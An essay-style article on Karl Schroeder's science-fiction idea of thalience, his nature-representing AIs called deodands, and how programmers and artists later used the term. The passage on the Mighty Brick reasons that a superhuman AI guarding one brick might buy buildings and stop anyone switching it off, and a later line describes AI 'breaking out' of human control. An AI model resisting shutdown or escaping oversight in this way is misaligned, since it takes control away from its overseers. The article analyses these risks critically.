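Schroeder calls a thalient system that acts in the world an actant. In some of his stories, actants are AIs that believe they are natural systems such as rivers, forests or pods of whales. His later fiction calls these AIs deodands. The Mighty Brick, in *Ashes of Candesce*, is an AI that thinks it is one particular brick lying on a floor somewhere. It does everything it can to make sure that the brick remains a brick, "but nothing beyond that". Schroeder said it doesn't matter if the AI has godlike intelligence, and asked whether such a thing was a threat.

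A brick on a floor can crack, or be thrown out when somebody renovates the building. A superhuman guardian would foresee this. It might buy the building, monitor the neighbours, and stop anyone from switching the guardian off, since it can't protect the brick while it is off. Each step makes the brick a little safer, but never perfectly safe. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to gain resources and resist interference. "Nothing beyond that" describes the Brick's ultimate goal, but it doesn't limit what the Brick may do to achieve it.

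Many people who worry about powerful AI would accept Schroeder's premise that great intelligence doesn't necessarily bring grand ambitions. They worry because a machine could pursue a narrow aim with great intelligence.

Schroeder's best reply would be that the Brick has an identity rather than a goal. "If it thinks it's a brick, it'll act like a brick", he said. On this reading, the AI's idea of itself restricts its methods as well as its aims, so it wouldn't buy buildings or hire guards. If it had thoroughly confused itself with the brick, it might not even protect the computer it runs on, so people could turn it off.

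But Schroeder also says that it is "fiercely protective", which a real brick cannot be. Once the AI makes any effort, it has stopped acting like a brick, and he doesn't say how much effort would be too much. The reply works even less well for actants that might be useful. Forests spread and rivers flood, so an AI that acted exactly like a river could flood a town.

The Brick is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 post, where Schroeder said that physical form ultimately determines values. The Brick's physical form is presumably whatever machinery it runs on, but its values come from a false belief about its form, and somebody would have to keep a godlike mind from noticing the error.

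Thalience makes this harder, because a thalient system forms its own categories. The AI might conclude that the brick is part of a floor, or that the whole building is one object, and start guarding that instead. To keep it harmless, its makers would have to decide for it what "brick" means, but then it would not be thalient by the novel's definition, because its voice would be theirs in disguise.

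The Winds had that freedom with respect to the settlers, and they could do great harm without hating anyone. Their removal of competing technologies is close to what instrumental convergence would predict. Shenoy had mentioned the Winds in his question, but Schroeder answered by discussing the Brick and didn't return to them. He could have said that the Winds' intelligence was about a whole planet, so they were bound to threaten anyone who didn't fit their plans for it. That answer would be consistent with enaction, but it would also mean the settlers' descendants had good reason to be afraid.

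## How have Schroeder and others used the idea since Ventus?

Schroeder set later stories much nearer to the present, with machine minds like the Winds but with much smaller territories. He calls these AIs deodands, and each one speaks for a single river, forest or lake. He first used the word as the title of a story, "Deodand", in the second *METAtropolis* audiobook. Around 2017 he told FactorDaily that he was writing a novel set on Earth twenty or thirty years from now, about what would happen if "the rivers woke up". That novel seems to be *Stealing Worlds* (2019).

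In English law, a deodand was an object that had caused someone's death, such as an ox-cart that ran a person over. The owner forfeited the object, or its value, to the Crown, until Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. Schroeder describes the cart as a legal person on trial for murder, but in practice the law treated it more like property. People could blame a medieval deodand for a death, but it couldn't own anything or sue anyone, unlike Schroeder's deodands, which are more like companies.

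### What a deodand knows and owns

Schroeder explained the mechanism around 2014, in a discussion with people interested in Ethereum, a blockchain network that runs contracts as software. They hoped to create decentralised autonomous corporations, or DACs, which would follow rules written in code and could hold and spend money without managers. Schroeder asked why legal personhood should stop at corporations. He suggested that a river, coral reef or mountain ecosystem could also have a DAC, with a charter defining the goods and services it provides. He wanted to "give the whales the tools to save themselves".

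Schroeder proposed that a DAC monitor an animal's behaviour and surroundings to work out the conditions in which it would probably thrive. He warned against imagining that a DAC could ask a whale what it wants. He had watched a hawk that morning from his office window in central Toronto. He didn't know whether it lived nearby or what it did in the local ecology, but he wrote that he could find out, and that the knowledge "could empower both of us". A deodand would learn about a hawk much as an ecologist does, but with more instruments and around the clock.

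*Stealing Worlds* imagines tools for putting the idea into practice. Cory Doctorow, who has known Schroeder since 1986, describes the novel's setting in Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder's "Stealing Worlds"* (2019). Sensors cover the world and check, among other things, whether people are obeying a ban on fossil fuels that came too late. Sura Neelin, on the run from her father's killers, hides among players of live-action games who use the same technology to trade favours and goods outside the market. The games are linked to automated corporations that earn money by shorting polluters, which usually means betting that a company's shares will fall. This is a clever way to fund a guardian of nature, but it works only if somebody makes polluters pay, because the bets lose money as long as pollution stays profitable.

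The deodands appear late in the novel. In *The Deeper You Go, the Bigger the Worlds Get* (2019), Weimer compares them to *genius loci*, the guardian spirits of places, and notes that they take on even the negative aspects of their landscapes. Sura eventually bargains with them, as General Lavin did with the Swans.

### Who draws the river?

For the anthology *METAtropolis: Green Space*, Schroeder and Mary Robinette Kowal, another science fiction writer, worked on the harder problem of what a deodand should decide. An AI that tried to make each wolf happy would let the wolves kill all the deer and then starve. Schroeder's answer comes from ecology and from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Every system is part of a larger one. Mice live on a forest floor, which is part of a forest, which is part of a watershed. Each system has "bounded freedom", meaning that it can act freely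 until it threatens the larger system. People would have to measure those limits and base each level's decisions on them.

The Winds already live under nearly the same rule, since they may do as they please once they have satisfied the planet's ecological template. That rule didn't protect the settlers, and Schroeder's version doesn't protect a village where a healthy watershed would flood, because the village is just another smaller system inside a larger one. Anyone who wanted the village to have special protection would have to add it to the rule.

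Schroeder conceded that setting these categories and boundaries "can never be freed entirely from politics". He added that he had made the same point in *Ventus*, and that politicising natural systems is far from a bad thing. He is right that measurement can't settle the matter. Sensors can show what follows from each choice, but people still have to decide whether a river includes its floodplain, the groundwater beneath it and the reservoir behind its dam. They also have to decide whether a healthy river is the one that existed before the dam or the one that fish have since adapted to.

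This gives up much of thalience. Nobody told the nanotechnology at the lake in *Ventus* what counted as a wave, whereas a river's DAC would begin with a charter in which people had already named the river, drawn its boundaries and listed its services. The list of services has the same fault as the flint that offers itself for making fires, because "I supply clean water" describes the river by its use to people.

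The river could keep a weaker kind of independence. A court that appoints a guardian decides who will speak for a child, but it doesn't decide in advance everything the child needs. Likewise, a deodand could report needs that the people who wrote its charter never expected.

A harder test is whether it could redraw its own boundary. Suppose it began to represent an aquifer outside its charter because its instruments showed that the river depended on it. People would still be defining the river if they could overrule this change, but if they couldn't, they would have made something close to a Wind. The problem would probably come up in practice. A commenter in the Ethereum discussion predicted that all DACs would fail unless they constantly updated their model of what they are and whom they serve.

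Schroeder now presents *Stealing Worlds* as the first of three novels spanning a thousand years, followed by *Lady of Mazes* and *Ventus*. He describes it as the story of how AI could "break out" of human control, so he seems to expect that people will lose the power to overrule AI.

### Pollution that wants to disappear

Schroeder returned to the same city and time in his short story "The Suicide of Our Troubles", which appeared in *Slate* on 28 November 2020, according to Author Wars' publication record. In a note of the same title on his website, he remarked that he had been writing about the personhood of natural systems for twenty years, which takes the theme back to *Ventus*.

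*Slate* also ran a response by Anna V. Smith, a journalist who has reported on the movement to give nature legal rights. In the story, as she describes it, AIs represent natural beings, hire lawyers and coordinate with activists. A lawyer named Nadine works out how to make cleaning up pollution profitable through a large biomass trading scheme, similar to carbon trading. Even slag piles and mercury poisoning have AIs, which look for ways to eliminate themselves.

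A slag pile that wants to disappear is hard to reconcile with what Schroeder said about the Mighty Brick, whose only ambition was to remain a brick. If identifying with a thing determined what an AI wanted, the slag pile would want to remain a slag pile. The neighbours want it gone, and the trading scheme turns their wish into a payment that the AI pursues. That might clean up a great deal of mercury, but it doesn't give the slag a voice of its own.

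Smith compares the story with real attempts to give nature legal standing. Residents of Toledo, Ohio, passed a bill of rights for the actual Lake Erie, and a judge struck it down in February 2020. New Zealand had more success with the Whanganui River, which became a legal person in 2017 as part of a reconciliation between the government and the Māori. Smith stresses that the designation centred on the relationship between the river and the Māori. The law defines the river as a living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its metaphysical elements, a definition no sensor would have produced. The human guardians who speak for the river are publicly known. A deodand might be less transparent, because an AI that claimed to be the river could hide the people who had drawn its boundaries.

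Smith mainly objects to the market, arguing that it will never value a relationship that nobody can sell and that the real costs of pollution are larger than any price. Her objection also applies to Schroeder's DACs, because a river run as a DAC has to earn money and will mostly communicate what it can charge for.

### Programmers and artists take up the word

Will Sargent had applied thalience to a more practical problem years earlier. His Terse Systems post, from June 2002 or later, concerns the Semantic Web, a project to label online information so that machines could process its meaning. The project needed an agreed set of human concepts, and Sargent argued that people don't have one. He had seen specifications for systems meant to work together that listed a "date field" without giving its length or format, and words such as "liberal" would be far harder to agree on.

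Sargent keeps the novel's idea that machines able to invent concepts may become unintelligible to us, but shows little interest in giving nature a voice. He treats thalience mainly as a communication problem, so he thinks we'll need something like diplomacy.

His own example suggests that diplomacy might not be enough. He notes that North Korea means something radically different by "reunification" from what most people would assume. Because both sides know the word, they may not notice that they disagree. Software can have the same problem with the date 3/4/2002, which an American program and a British one will both accept but store as different days. A deodand that called its river "healthy" could mislead people in this way. If it invented a new word instead, people would at least know that they hadn't understood.

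Sargent also predicted that people would be trying to define "punk" to a machine in ten or twenty years. Language models can now explain punk quite well, and nobody had to agree on a definition, because the models learned the word from how people use it. This solves much of the problem he saw in teaching machines our concepts. It helps much less with the reverse case, where a machine has a concept that no person has ever written about.

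FoAM, the network of artists and engineers, gave the idea a gentler meaning. Kuzmanović and Gaffney write in their FoAM essay that the group has used the word since the early 2000s to evoke a world where technology acts as a steward for ecosystems of many species. FoAM's *A Green Guide* (2023) describes the group's work on thalience as speculation about AI that supports "the flourishing of complex ecosystems". The essay still quotes the novel's definition, but being a steward requires less than having a voice, since an irrigation system can help a forest flourish without having any categories of its own.

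One FoAM project, Machine Wilderness, is fairly closely tied to the term because the essay calls its imagined thalient future "a machine wilderness". According to FoAM's *Machine Wilderness*, the programme grew out of long-term research by Theun Karelse, who developed it with Alice Smits of the art organisation Zone2Source. Teams of people from different backgrounds do fieldwork and build prototype machines that engage with the local ecology. Seven artists or artist duos also held residencies at ARTIS, the Amsterdam zoo.

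Machine Wilderness treats nature as the framework that technology must adhere to, whereas biomimicry borrows nature's designs for human purposes. Its teams try to make machines fit into an ecosystem, as the machines on Ventus did with people, and aren't looking for technical fixes to environmental problems. This is closer to the Rewilding than to thalience, since a machine could suit a marsh perfectly while using only the concepts its builders gave it.

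Kuzmanović and Gaffney are less hopeful about AI as it has developed, which they say has led to "a further concentration of capital and control". Deodands would face the same danger, because whoever owned the sensors and servers would strongly influence what the river said. FoAM's *Greetings fellow earthlings, and welcome* lists thalience alongside Zoöps, organisations that bring the interests of nonhuman life into their decisions. A Zoöp does this through a human representative, called a Speaker for the Living, so it does not claim that nature is speaking for itself.

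Arizona State University's Project Hieroglyph, which published an anthology of optimistic science fiction, was more interested in the scientific side. Its profile of Schroeder, *Featured Contributor*, describes thalient systems as engineered systems that could generate their own categories and might collaborate with humans on questions such as "What is the world really made of?" FoAM's looser usage doesn't require a system to have its own categories. But the profile leaves out the machine's dream of self-determination, and the collaboration it describes is on the humans' questions. A system with its own categories might not think of the world as made of anything, and working with it would be more interesting, though also more frustrating, if it could reject the question.

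### How far the word has travelled

According to biographical notes on Schroeder, thalience has "some currency" in AI and computer networking circles. But when Shenoy remarked that people seemed to be mentioning it more often, Schroeder told FactorDaily, "I honestly don't know what kind of prevalence the idea has." A keynote speaker had recently discussed the idea at a London conference, and he learned from her afterwards, to his complete surprise, that she often used it professionally.

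There are a few traces of thalience in networking. Sargent's post is about getting computer systems to understand each other. In the Ethereum discussion, someone joked about a "massive thalient currency flow" to a corporation of whales, though they may have learned the word from Schroeder, who was there. Neither is evidence that engineers built anything with the idea.

The word seems to have had little or no influence on AI research. Researchers who study what concepts a neural network has formed usually call their subject interpretability or representation learning. The work on whether two AI scientists agree addressed a question close to Schroeder's in ordinary technical language. It is fair to say that "thalience" has "some currency" if that means a few programmers, artists and speakers like the word, but misleading if it implies that the word is an established technical term.

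Science fiction readers probably know thalience best. The 2020 World Science Fiction Convention, held online, scheduled a session called "Thalience and Sentience" for 2 August, and Schroeder invited readers of his website to join. The question for the session was whether the two really differ. They do, because sentience usually means the capacity to feel, and a deodand might defend a polluted river effectively without suffering.

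From March to June 2025, Schroeder wrote in his newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*, about settling Mars, flying cars, the Canadian north and American politics, but none of the headlines mentions thalience. The most relevant post, from 14 March, reuses the title of his 2011 essay, "I Am the Very Model of a Singularitarian". In the post's subtitle, he calls the singularity "a ridiculous idea" and says that we are getting the Technological Maximum instead, his name for the stalemate in which nobody can build a device that others can't copy.

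Schroeder's view of the singularity has hardened. In 2011 he allowed that all his ideas could be wrong, and in 2012 he still called the singularity possible. The alternative he proposes has also changed, from a more self-willed world to one where technological competition has reached its limit. In April 2025 he asked who would benefit if robots ran the factories that Donald Trump had promised to bring back to the United States. He had already imagined one answer in *Stealing Worlds*, where people who lost their jobs to automation build a second economy and end up negotiating with the deodands.
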